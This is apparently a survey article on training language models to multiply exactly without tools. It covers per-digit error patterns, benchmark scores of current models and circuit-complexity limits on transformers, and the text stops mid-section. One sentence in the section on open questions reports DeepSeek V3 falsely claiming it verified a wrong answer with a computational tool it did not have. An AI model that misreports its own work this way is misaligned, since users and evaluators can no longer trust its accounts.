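# Training language models to do exact arithmetic without a calculator

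## What the gap is, and how a product is worked out digit by digit

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Exact arithmetic on long numbers has been a persistent weakness. A model that has to state the product of two long numbers immediately makes far more mistakes than the same model with a calculator or room to write out the steps. Researchers have tried to fix this through training. Some use very large arithmetic datasets, as for the MathGLM models. Others train models on written steps and gradually remove them, a method called stepwise internalization, and others mark each digit's place in its number. Researchers disagree about whether the networks' architecture rules out multiplying in one go or training has so far failed to teach it.

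A model's measured accuracy at arithmetic depends on what it may do before it answers. In the *tool condition*, it may use a calculator or run code. With *written steps*, also called chain of thought or scratchpad, it has no tool but writes intermediate results before its answer. For a *direct answer*, it has no tool and writes nothing before the answer. The *arithmetic gap* is accuracy in the tool condition minus accuracy with a direct answer, on the same problems.

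A calculator multiplies without error, so on bare products the gap is roughly the share of problems the model gets wrong when it answers directly. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million weights, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers (4-by-4 multiplication). It got essentially every test product right when it wrote out the steps, but only 29% when it answered directly. If that model had a calculator and copied the numbers correctly, the arithmetic gap would be about 71 percentage points. On word problems, a model with a tool usually writes a short program, so its score depends on understanding the problem as well as on calculating.

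The conditions are not completely distinct. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, warn that some proprietary models that can multiply long numbers may be using tools, so an answer without visible working is not necessarily a direct answer. Written steps can also leave out the hard part. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a small model's working for 983 × 43. The model splits the numbers into hundreds, tens and units and gets all six smaller products right. It then has to add the six in a single step, in effect answering an addition problem directly, and writes 43,992 instead of 42,269.

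### Three explanations for one low score

A model can score equally badly on direct answers for three reasons, each with a different remedy. There may be no setting of its weights that computes the product, in which case the function is not *expressible* for that network, and it needs a different architecture or written steps. A good setting may exist that ordinary training does not find, so the function is expressible but not *learnable*, and the model needs a different way of training. Or the model may have seen too few suitable examples, or none, and needs more or better data.

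Researchers have defended each of these readings. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, most likely cannot learn a general method for multiplying long numbers without breaking the problem into steps. They list written steps and calculator calls as remedies. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, included scarce data among the likely causes, because arithmetic makes up a small share of internet text and models train on that text only once or twice.

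There is good evidence that a transformer can learn to multiply short numbers without writing out the steps. Bai and colleagues trained the same small transformer design in two ways to multiply two 4-digit numbers, and tested both versions on direct answers. The version trained only on questions and final answers (*answer-only training*) got under 1% right. The version whose training began with written steps and gradually removed them got 100% right. So weights that solve the task exist for that model size and number length, but answer-only training didn't find them.

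The layout of the examples can matter just as much. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a somewhat larger transformer on a million 4-by-4 problems with answers only. It reached 1% when the digits were adjacent and 89% when they were separated by spaces. The 1% comes from a single run and the 89% is the best of three (the others reached 80% and 78%), but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Neither experiment included twenty-digit numbers, for which a network of the same size could still lack the capacity.

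### What a transformer does with a number

A transformer reads text as *tokens*, chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and in some models one token can contain several digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) notes that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have single tokens for numbers like 147, while Gemma 2 reads one digit at a time. Most of the small models in this literature also use one token per digit.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a *position encoding*, which marks the token's place in the sequence. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, *attention* brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, in proportions that depend on what the tokens contain, and a second component transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Next-token training adjusts the weights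 to make the token that actually followed more probable. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical small model for arithmetic, with six layers and about 10.6 million weights.

A model has the same number of layers whatever the question. With six layers, each token gets six rounds of attention, whether the problem is 3 × 4 or 8,331 × 5,015. Written steps get around this limit because each extra token brings another pass through all the layers and leaves a result in the text for later tokens to use. Deng and colleagues point out that written steps also help during training, by showing the model how to do the task. Only the first benefit requires the model to write out the steps when it answers.

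A direct answer also has a little of this extra room. An eight-digit product with one token per digit takes eight passes, and each can use the digits already written. The spaces in the experiment by Satariyan and colleagues add more passes, though they carry no intermediate results. They guess that each space gives the next digit a position used for nothing else, but they have not yet tested this against alternatives such as the extra computation or a better alignment of the columns.

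Gambardella and colleagues measured how much the earlier digits of an answer matter. They gave pretrained models two solved examples, then had them answer directly. On 592 × 392 = 232,064, the Llama 2 models were confident and correct about the leading 2 but struggled with the final 4, even though it is just 2 × 2. When the researchers supplied the first five digits, the larger model's confidence in the 4 more than tripled. Over ten 5-by-5 problems, supplying the earlier digits raised its average confidence in the last digit from 0.13 to 0.43.

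This is odd, since the units digit does not depend on the answer's other digits. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models internally represent whether the digits so far are right, and continue differently when those digits are wrong. They suggest that the models find the leading digit by rounding. Rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which also starts with a 2.

### Columns and carries

To multiply two numbers, number their digits from the right, starting at zero, so that $a_0$ is the units digit of the first number and $b_0$ that of the second. A *partial product* $a_i b_j$ is the product of one digit from each. It belongs to place $i+j$ of the result, because tens times tens make hundreds. Adding up everything that belongs to place $k$ gives the *column sum*:

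$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

A column sum can have more than one digit. The last digit stays in its place and the rest moves one place to the left as the *carry*, $r_k$:

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad r_{-1} = 0$$

Here $c_k$ is the digit of the result, "mod 10" keeps the remainder after division by ten, and the half-brackets round down.

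In 12 × 34, the units column holds 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column holds 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the hundreds column holds 1 × 3 = 3. Working up from the units, the 8 stays as it is, the 10 leaves a 0 and carries 1, and the 3 becomes 4, giving 408. The method taught in schools uses the same four partial products but groups them by row, as 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360.

The columns become very unequal with longer numbers. These are the counts for multiplying two four-digit numbers, where the result has up to eight digits. The largest carries occur in 9,999 × 9,999.

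| Place $k$ (0 = units) | Partial products in the column | Partial products that can affect the digit | Largest possible carry into the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | 9 |

The middle columns collect the most partial products and receive the largest carries, whereas a carry is never more than 1 when two numbers are added. Rounding nearly always gives the leading digit, even though the top digits depend on every partial product through the carries and should be the hardest judging by the third column of the table. In a rare exception given by Gambardella and colleagues, the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with a 9 and the square of the next whole number begins with a 1. The units digit needs only one partial product. Neither shortcut works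 in the middle. In 9,999 × 9,999, place 4 adds up to 278 with its carry and only the 8 stays, so an estimate that is off by 1% gives the wrong digit.

Trained models fail in this pattern. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a one-layer transformer got each digit right when it answered five-digit by five-digit multiplications directly. The units digit was always right, and the leading digit was right in 91% of cases. Six of the ten digits, all in the middle, were right between 9% and 14% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports the same U-shaped accuracy curve for two much larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on products of three- to five-digit numbers.

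Carries must also cause some of the difficulty on their own, apart from the number of partial products. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, where no column holds more than one partial product. The transformer still learned the digits from both ends inwards.

### Writing the units first

People write numbers from the highest digit to the lowest, but carries move from the lowest digit to the highest. A model that answers in the usual order therefore has to choose the leading digit before it has written the lower digits, whose carries can change it. Even in addition, changing one units digit can change the leading digit of the answer, since 499 + 500 is 999 and 499 + 501 is 1000. Lee and colleagues prove that any method that writes a sum from the highest digit down needs access to all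 the digits of both numbers from the start. A method that works from the units up needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

*Reversed digit order* uses this by having the model write the units first, so the answer to 128 + 367 is written as 594 instead of 495. For direct answers to sums of numbers with up to three digits, Lee and colleagues measured 87.18% accuracy in the usual order and 99.97% in reversed order.

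The carry never appears in such an answer, but the model can work it out from the written digits. If two digits add up to 9 and the digit below them in the answer is a 0, then a carry came in and another goes out. This also works for multiplication by a single digit, where carries stay below 9, but it fails when both numbers are long. In 4-by-4 multiplication a carry can be as large as 35, and the written digit determines it only up to a multiple of ten, so carries of 5, 15, 25 and 35 all leave the same digit.

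This may partly explain the mixed results of Qiu and colleagues, whose models also answered directly. When multiplying five-digit numbers by one digit, reversing the answer raised a one-layer model's accuracy from 89.8% to 99.8%. On 5-by-5 multiplication, the same model stayed at 0% in either order, while reversal raised a model with more layers from 79.1% to 99.9%. Their explanation is that a single layer cannot handle the many intermediate results, whatever the order of the digits. In division, where the calculation starts from the highest digit, reversing the answer lowered the deeper model's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%, which fits the idea that digits should be written in the order they are calculated.

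Reversing the digits doesn't always help, even in addition. Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer to add four numbers of up to three digits and found that it learned faster in the usual order. It learned the highest digits first in both orders. Their model was about the size of Lee and colleagues' but saw a million training examples. Lee and colleagues compared the two orders on at most about ten thousand examples, and their model added only two numbers. It is hard to say which difference matters, but reversed order seems to help a lot only for some tasks and training sets.

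### Counting whole answers

Nearly all the accuracy figures in this field use *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. This is sensible for arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes a product wrong. Partial credit can give a high score to an answer that is far off. In an example from *Number Cookbook* (2024), the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321. Eight of thirteen digits match, for a score of 0.62, although the number is too small by a factor of more than 70.

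Under exact match, one wrong digit also makes the whole answer wrong, so small error rates per digit compound. If each of the 8 digits of a product were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would be right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). With 20 digits, as in 10-by-10-digit multiplication, it would be right about 36% of the time. A steady improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden leap in whole-answer accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about the seemingly abrupt new abilities of larger models.

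In practice, some digits are much less reliable than others. After answer-only training, Bai and colleagues' small model got about 81% of its digits right. If the errors had been spread evenly and independently, about 19% of whole answers would have been correct, but only about 1% were. Training had stalled on the middle digits, and a few places that are wrong on most problems are enough to spoil nearly every answer. Satariyan and colleagues observe that a model at 50% exact match, for example, has mastered several places completely and still struggles with a few, so its score does not mean it is halfway to multiplying.

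## How well current general-purpose models multiply without a tool

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right when it answered directly after seeing a few solved examples. The best current models do far better on numbers twice as long. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested how well 13 large models directly answer the same 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Four models got more than 90% right, and the other nine ranged from 31.5% to 77%.

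### Direct answers

| Model | Developer | Direct answers right, 4-by-4 | Did the researchers start the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 99.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 98.5% | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 96.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 92.0% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 77.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 71.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 70.6% | Yes |
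| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 69.6% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 65.7% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 61.0% | Yes |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 42.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 33.2% | No |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 31.5% | Yes |

If a calculator brought all of these models to 100% on 4-by-4 problems, the arithmetic gap would range from about 1 percentage point for Qwen3.5-397B to nearly 70 for GLM-4.7.

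The last column matters because many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out steps (often hidden from the user) before they reply. Baherwani and colleagues switched this mode off, showed each model ten solved examples and told it to reply with just the number. For ten of the models, they also began the reply with "Answer:" so the number had to come next. The other three models don't allow this, so they could still write steps in the reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained steps. Discarding them can inflate a model's score if it writes steps mainly on the harder problems. In a side test with chains of small calculations, Opus 4.5 wrote steps in 61% of its replies and got 67.4% of the rest right. When the researchers began its replies for it, it almost never wrote steps and its accuracy was 57.0%.

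The distortion is probably small for multiplication, at least for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The error margins on their scores are about as wide as we would expect from 1,000 answers, which suggests that the researchers discarded few answers.

On other lengths, Baherwani and colleagues say only that most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without reasoning, and that five-digit ones are too hard for even the most capable models. They give no figures for either claim. Figures would be especially useful for the five-digit claim, since two models score above 98% on four digits.

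The way a model is run also changes its score. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting the models, but 90.6% on the same problems when the researchers ran it themselves. Without the ten solved examples it got 0.0%, which looks more like a failure to reply in the right format than an inability to multiply. Baherwani and colleagues therefore warn against reading their table as a ranking.

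The 90.6% is arguably the study's most informative number, because Alibaba publishes this model's weights and a copy on the researchers' own machines has no hidden calculator to call. So at least one general-purpose model can do about nine in ten 4-by-4 multiplications directly.

A model with high accuracy can still fail on easy problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for where a model makes its first mistake. Told to answer with only the integer, GPT-5.2 got every product right when both factors were at most 126. But it got the middle digit of 127 × 82 wrong, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414.

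Sato ran the same test on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba. On all products up to 99 × 99, accuracy rose from 55.0% for the smallest model to 98.6% for the two largest. The largest model still made its first mistake when a factor reached 43. Across five phrasings of the request, the largest size the 14-billion-weight model reached without an error ranged from 26 to 43.

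Sato also used C4, a large public collection of web text, to check whether the models did better on problems that are common on the web. The correlation between frequency and accuracy fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, and Sato reads this as a shift from memorizing products to calculating them. Part of the fall is probably a statistical effect, since a model that makes almost no errors has little variation in accuracy for frequency to explain. C4 is also only a stand-in for whatever Alibaba trained on.

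Much smaller models still multiply poorly without a tool. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models on 16,991 products, from single-digit pairs up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. They limited replies to ten tokens, which leaves no real room to write out intermediate steps.

| Model | Direct answers right, all lengths |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% |
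| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% |

Nearly half of these problems multiply two-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, so the total scores overstate how well the models multiply longer numbers. Gemma got 40% of the 2-by-2 problems right but only 2.6% of the 3-by-3 ones, while Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the 3-by-3 ones right. The smallest model scored highest and Llama, which has several times as many weights, scored lowest, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Training seems a likely explanation, although the models also split numbers into tokens differently.

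The wrong answers were rarely far off. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bolton and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern in the other two Qwen models and did not find it in Gemma or Llama.

### With written steps

Reasoning before answering helps models most on long numbers. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals. Their main score is roughly the share of significant digits a model gets right before its first error. Without reasoning, no model scored above 60% on multiplication, or about the first nine of 15 digits. Models that reasoned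 at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. Models did addition very well with little or no reasoning.

More recent results come from *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal web test that gives each model five attempts at each of seven fixed problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 correctly. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

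The models could reason before answering, so these scores don't measure direct answers. *are llms any good at mental math*, a write-up of the first run in May 2025, reproduces some of the replies. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini-high correctly multiplied 1,234,567 by 8,901,234 by splitting the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, multiplying the first number by each part and adding the results. Several models in that run had a reasoning mode switched on. The description of the 2026 run mentions no change to the use of reasoning.

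In May 2025, the best models solved six of the seven problems, and none got credit for the nine-digit one. The perfect scores a year later are not reliable evidence of a breakthrough, because the 2025 test had the wrong expected answer to that problem. The test was written in JavaScript, whose ordinary numbers are reliable only up to about 9 quadrillion, so the exact product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, was rounded. If the marking compared every digit, it would have rejected a correct answer. The 2026 update fixed the expected value without rerunning the older models.

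The six-digit and seven-digit problems are a better guide to progress. Only 24% and 10% of models solved them in 2025, while the three models with perfect scores in 2026 solved them all five times. But the test has only seven problems, and people often multiply numbers like 12,345 and 987,654,321 on the web, so a model may have seen some of the answers. Single results are also noisy. In the 2025 table, GPT-4.1 failed 12,345 × 6,789 but solved 123,456 × 789,012.

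### Typed, pictured and spoken problems

People also give models arithmetic in screenshots or by voice, where a wrong answer could come from misreading the numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) presented the same 10,000 multiplications as typed text, as images and, for models that accept sound, as audio, to separate misreading from miscalculation. It also tested number words in place of digits.

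They rated the difficulty of each problem with a measure they call arithmetic load:

$$C = (\text{total digits}) \times (\text{non-zero digits})$$

Both counts are totals across the two numbers, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. Zeros raise the load less than other digits do because they produce no partial products to add. The measure leaves out carries, but including them improved predictions of accuracy only slightly.

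For each model and format, Balter and colleagues fitted a curve giving the probability of a correct answer at each load. The table applies their curves for typed digits to numbers without zeros, which have loads of 36, 64 and 100.

| Model | Load at which accuracy falls to 50% | 3-by-3 | 4-by-4 | 5-by-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
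| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 86% | 19% | under 1% |

These percentages are estimates from fitted curves that explain only 38% to 64% of the variation in results, but the drop between three and five digits is far too large to be a fitting error. It is also consistent with what Baherwani and colleagues say about those lengths.

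The format of the problem affected accuracy less than the load did. In a separate check, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most errors came from the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50% accuracy at almost the same load in all five formats, including audio. The weakest results were on images of number words, where the load at 50% accuracy dropped from 69 to 61 for GPT-5.4 and from 70 to 51 for Grok 4.20.

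Balter and colleagues do not report the prompt for the accuracy tests or say whether the models could write steps, so it is unclear which condition these results belong to. Qwen3-VL-235B got 72% on 4-by-4 problems, close to the 69.6% that its text-only relative Qwen3-235B got with direct answers, which suggests that it wrote few or no steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly did write steps, since it produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour per format where they took minutes. It made no errors up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only at a load of around 360, roughly that of multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

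To find out which written method the two Qwen models favour, the same study measured the probability each model assigned to the opening words of three methods: working column by column, splitting a number into parts (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding first and correcting afterwards. Both models assigned the highest probability to splitting, though the smaller one did so only narrowly on typed problems. These probabilities describe how the models would begin a written solution and may have little to do with how they produce a direct answer.

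Balter and colleagues then trained separate add-ons for each model on roughly 850 worked examples of a single method. The training made both models less accurate. Over 432 comparisons, the smaller model went from right to wrong 113 times and from wrong to right once, and the larger model went from right to wrong 117 times and from wrong to right 4 times. Almost all the changes caused by an add-on trained only on the general format of a worked solution were also for the worse, so the choice of method was probably not the cause. Hundreds of examples of written steps seem to be enough to disrupt a large model's existing way of multiplying but too few to replace it.

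### What tests of finished models leave open

Kreitner and colleagues treat the scores of proprietary models as upper bounds because a commercial model may use a tool without showing it. They did this even though they told the models not to use calculators and the visible reasoning looked like working by hand. Frequent wrong answers are some evidence against hidden tools, but high scores like GPT-5.5's don't provide that evidence. Models can also misreport their tool use. In the 2025 run of *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek V3 claimed to have confirmed its wrong answer with a "reliable computational tool" that it didn't have.

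Models can still make mistakes when they have a tool, so the gap between a model's accuracy with and without one can be a little smaller than the share of problems it gets wrong on its own. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it sometimes didn't use code or copied the result incorrectly.

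Improvements in these scores are hard to explain, mainly because developers do not publish how much arithmetic their models trained on. OpenAI's score on four-digit by four-digit multiplication rose from 33.2% with GPT-5.2 to 98.5% with GPT-5.5. The cause could be more multiplication examples, a larger network, training on written steps that were later removed, or working that the testers could not see. Testers can rule out hidden tools when a model's weights are published, but the weights don't reveal the training data.

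A success is more informative than a failure. Qwen3.5-397B multiplies four-digit numbers correctly on the researchers' own machines, so its layers must be sufficient for most problems of that length. GLM-4.7 gets two thirds of the same problems wrong, but the cause could be its architecture, training method or data.

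## What theory says a fixed number of layers can compute

Tests on four-digit numbers don't show whether the same number of layers would be enough for forty-digit numbers, or whether any transformer could multiply such numbers without written steps. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs as its input grows, partly answers these questions. A single multiplication doesn't need more layers as the numbers get longer, but an expression with many nested operations probably needs more layers as the expression grows.

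### Circuits that count

Theorists model a pass through a transformer as a *Boolean circuit*, a network of simple gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, $n$, so a method for all lengths is a family of circuits, one for each length.

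*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the three classes of circuit families that matter for transformers. In all three, circuit size is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two numbers |
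| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that count | Fixed | Adding $n$ numbers, multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows with the logarithm of $n$ | Evaluating a true-or-false formula |

A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Without such gates, a circuit may need more levels for longer inputs. For example, combining eight values in pairs takes three levels and combining sixteen takes four, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

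Each class contains the one above it in the table. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is also smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it.

### Why a single multiplication fits

In binary, a partial product is 1 only if both digits are 1, so one level of AND gates can produce all $n^2$ of them at once. The circuit then has to add the $n$ rows they form. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to handle the carries without going through the columns one at a time.

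In long multiplication, the rows to add for 999 × 999 are 8,991, 89,910 and 899,100. From the units up, the digits in each place add up to 1, 10, 19, 26, 17 and 8. The last digit of each sum stays in its place, and the first digit of any two-digit sum moves one place to the left. This can happen in every place at the same time, which turns the three rows into two, 876,901 and 121,100. With a dozen rows or more, a sum can have three digits, so the method first groups the digits into larger blocks.

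When only two numbers are left, no carry is more than 1, and a place whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives. Whether a carry arrives at a place therefore depends only on the nearest lower place whose digits don't add up to 9. A carry arrives if those digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise none does. The rule can be applied to all places at once. In 876,901 + 121,100, the hundreds digits add up to 10, so the thousands digit is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the product is 998,001.

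The method takes the same number of steps for three digits as for three thousand, but it needs the threshold gates of TC⁰ because adding up the digits in each place involves counting.

### What a transformer's layers can do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. They assume *logarithmic precision*, which means that the bits in each of the network's internal numbers are proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is realistic, since GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens, which can be numbered with 11 bits, and the network's internal numbers typically have 16 or 32. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

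A transformer processes all positions at the same time, and attention averages over them. Counting gates can compute that average at a fixed depth, so intuitively a fixed number of layers also needs only a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general tradeoff, in which the parallel design that makes transformers efficient to train also keeps their computation shallow.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on what a transformer can compute. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the bound doesn't rule it out, but to show that a transformer can multiply, someone has to construct one that does.

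Merrill and Sabharwal give a partial result by describing a transformer that can run any TC⁰ circuit described in its input. It could multiply if the prompt contained a multiplication circuit, but the procedure would then come from the prompt rather than its weights.

Feng, Yang and colleagues prove that for any length $n$, there is a transformer with logarithmic precision that correctly multiplies two $n$-digit numbers and writes out the product as a direct answer. Its number of layers doesn't depend on $n$, but its width, the amount of information it holds for each token, grows with $n^2$, which is also the number of partial products.

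The constructions for arithmetic use the ordinary parts of a transformer. Attention can copy a digit from the one position that matches a query, or average the values at a set of positions. A component with four hidden units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

The theorem doesn't specify how many layers the network needs, so we can't tell from it whether six or twelve are enough. Because the width grows with the length of the numbers, each network works only up to some maximum length. For addition, by contrast, a network of one fixed size can handle numbers of any length if its precision grows logarithmically with that length.

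### When one result feeds the next

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied expressions with many nested operations, such as 2 × (3 + 4 × (5 − 1)). They avoided large numbers by calculating modulo a prime, so that every number fits in one token and every operation is a lookup in a small table. Modulo 11, for example, 4 × 4 is 5, and the whole expression also comes to 5.

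Unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, no fixed number of layers is enough to evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length directly. Making the network wider doesn't help if the width grows no faster than a fixed power of the expression's length. One way to see why is that arithmetic can express any true-or-false formula. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x.

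Evaluating true-or-false formulas is complete for NC¹, meaning that it is in NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ reduces to it. If TC⁰ circuits could evaluate all such formulas, the two classes would be equal. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) notes that arithmetic expressions also reduce to true-or-false formulas, so evaluating nested arithmetic is in NC¹, and it is complete for the class too.

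Writing out intermediate steps removes this obstacle. Feng, Zhang and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer of fixed width that solves expressions of any length by rewriting them repeatedly, carrying out one more operation each time. Each token requires another pass through the layers, so the effective depth grows with the length of the working. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), earlier proofs had shown that an NC¹-complete problem can be solved in a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

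A calculation becomes hard in this sense when it nests different operations so that each result feeds the next, not simply when it is long. Adding a thousand numbers is in TC⁰ because the order doesn't matter and the carries can be handled in parallel. This distinction matters for the MathGLM paper, which compares models trained with and without intermediate steps on expressions with several operations.

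Feng, Zhang and colleagues also trained small transformers on a million expressions with four, five or six operations. Three layers were enough for nearly perfect accuracy when the models were trained to write out their steps. Models trained to answer directly did much worse, even with up to five layers. Across this task and three others, extra layers usually helped these models, but their accuracy mostly stayed below 60%. In a separate test, a model trained with written steps on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

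These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it, because it guarantees only that direct answers fail at some length, which could be far beyond six operations. For expressions this short, some setting of a five-layer network's weights may well give the right answer directly, and training may have failed to find it.

### How many bits the network needs

Feng, Yang and colleagues also studied low precision, where the number of bits stays the same however long the input gets. This matters because companies often run models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory and time. The table gives a sufficient width for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

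| Task, with numbers of $n$ digits | Logarithmic precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | A fixed width | Proportional to $n^2$ |
| Adding many numbers | A fixed width | No fixed power of the input size is enough |
| Multiplying two numbers | Proportional to $n^2$ | No fixed power of the input size is enough |

At low precision, the network can't keep a large count in one place, which limits it to AC⁰. Multiplication is outside that class because it can be used to count. For example, the middle digit of 10,101 × 10,101 = 102,030,201 is 3 because three pairs of ones contribute to it. Replacing one of the ones with a zero, as in 10,001 × 10,101 = 101,020,101, reduces that digit to 2. A network that multiplies correctly can therefore take a majority vote, which AC⁰ circuits provably can't do.

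The proof uses a version of the task in which the model writes only the lower digits of the product, starting with the most significant of them. The first digit it writes is therefore near the middle of the full product, where trained models make most of their mistakes. Unlike the result about nested expressions, this result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

Feng, Yang and colleagues tested how precision affects direct answers by training transformers with three and five layers on 51.2 million examples, using either 32-bit numbers or the 16-bit format bfloat16. Both versions got over 94% on addition with up to 32 digits. On decimal multiplication, the 16-bit models did clearly worse than the 32-bit ones at three digits with three layers, and at four digits with five layers.

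One possible reason is that a single bfloat16 value can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, while a column sum in multiplying two 4-digit numbers can reach 324. A network can spread a count over several values, so this isn't a strict limit.

Llama-3.1-8B, an existing model, showed a similar loss when its precision was reduced from 16 bits to 4. Even with extra training on arithmetic, a 4-bit version was in some cases no better than the original 16-bit model. The first experiment used 16 bits as its low precision, while the second used it as the higher precision. The experiments therefore show that fewer bits make arithmetic less accurate, but not how many bits are enough for numbers of a particular length.

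### The ceiling of a task

The theorems above are about getting every problem right. A model that got 99% of long products right would be useful all the same, so it is worth knowing what accuracy is possible. He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the highest accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C} \Pr\left[C(x) = y(x)\right]$$

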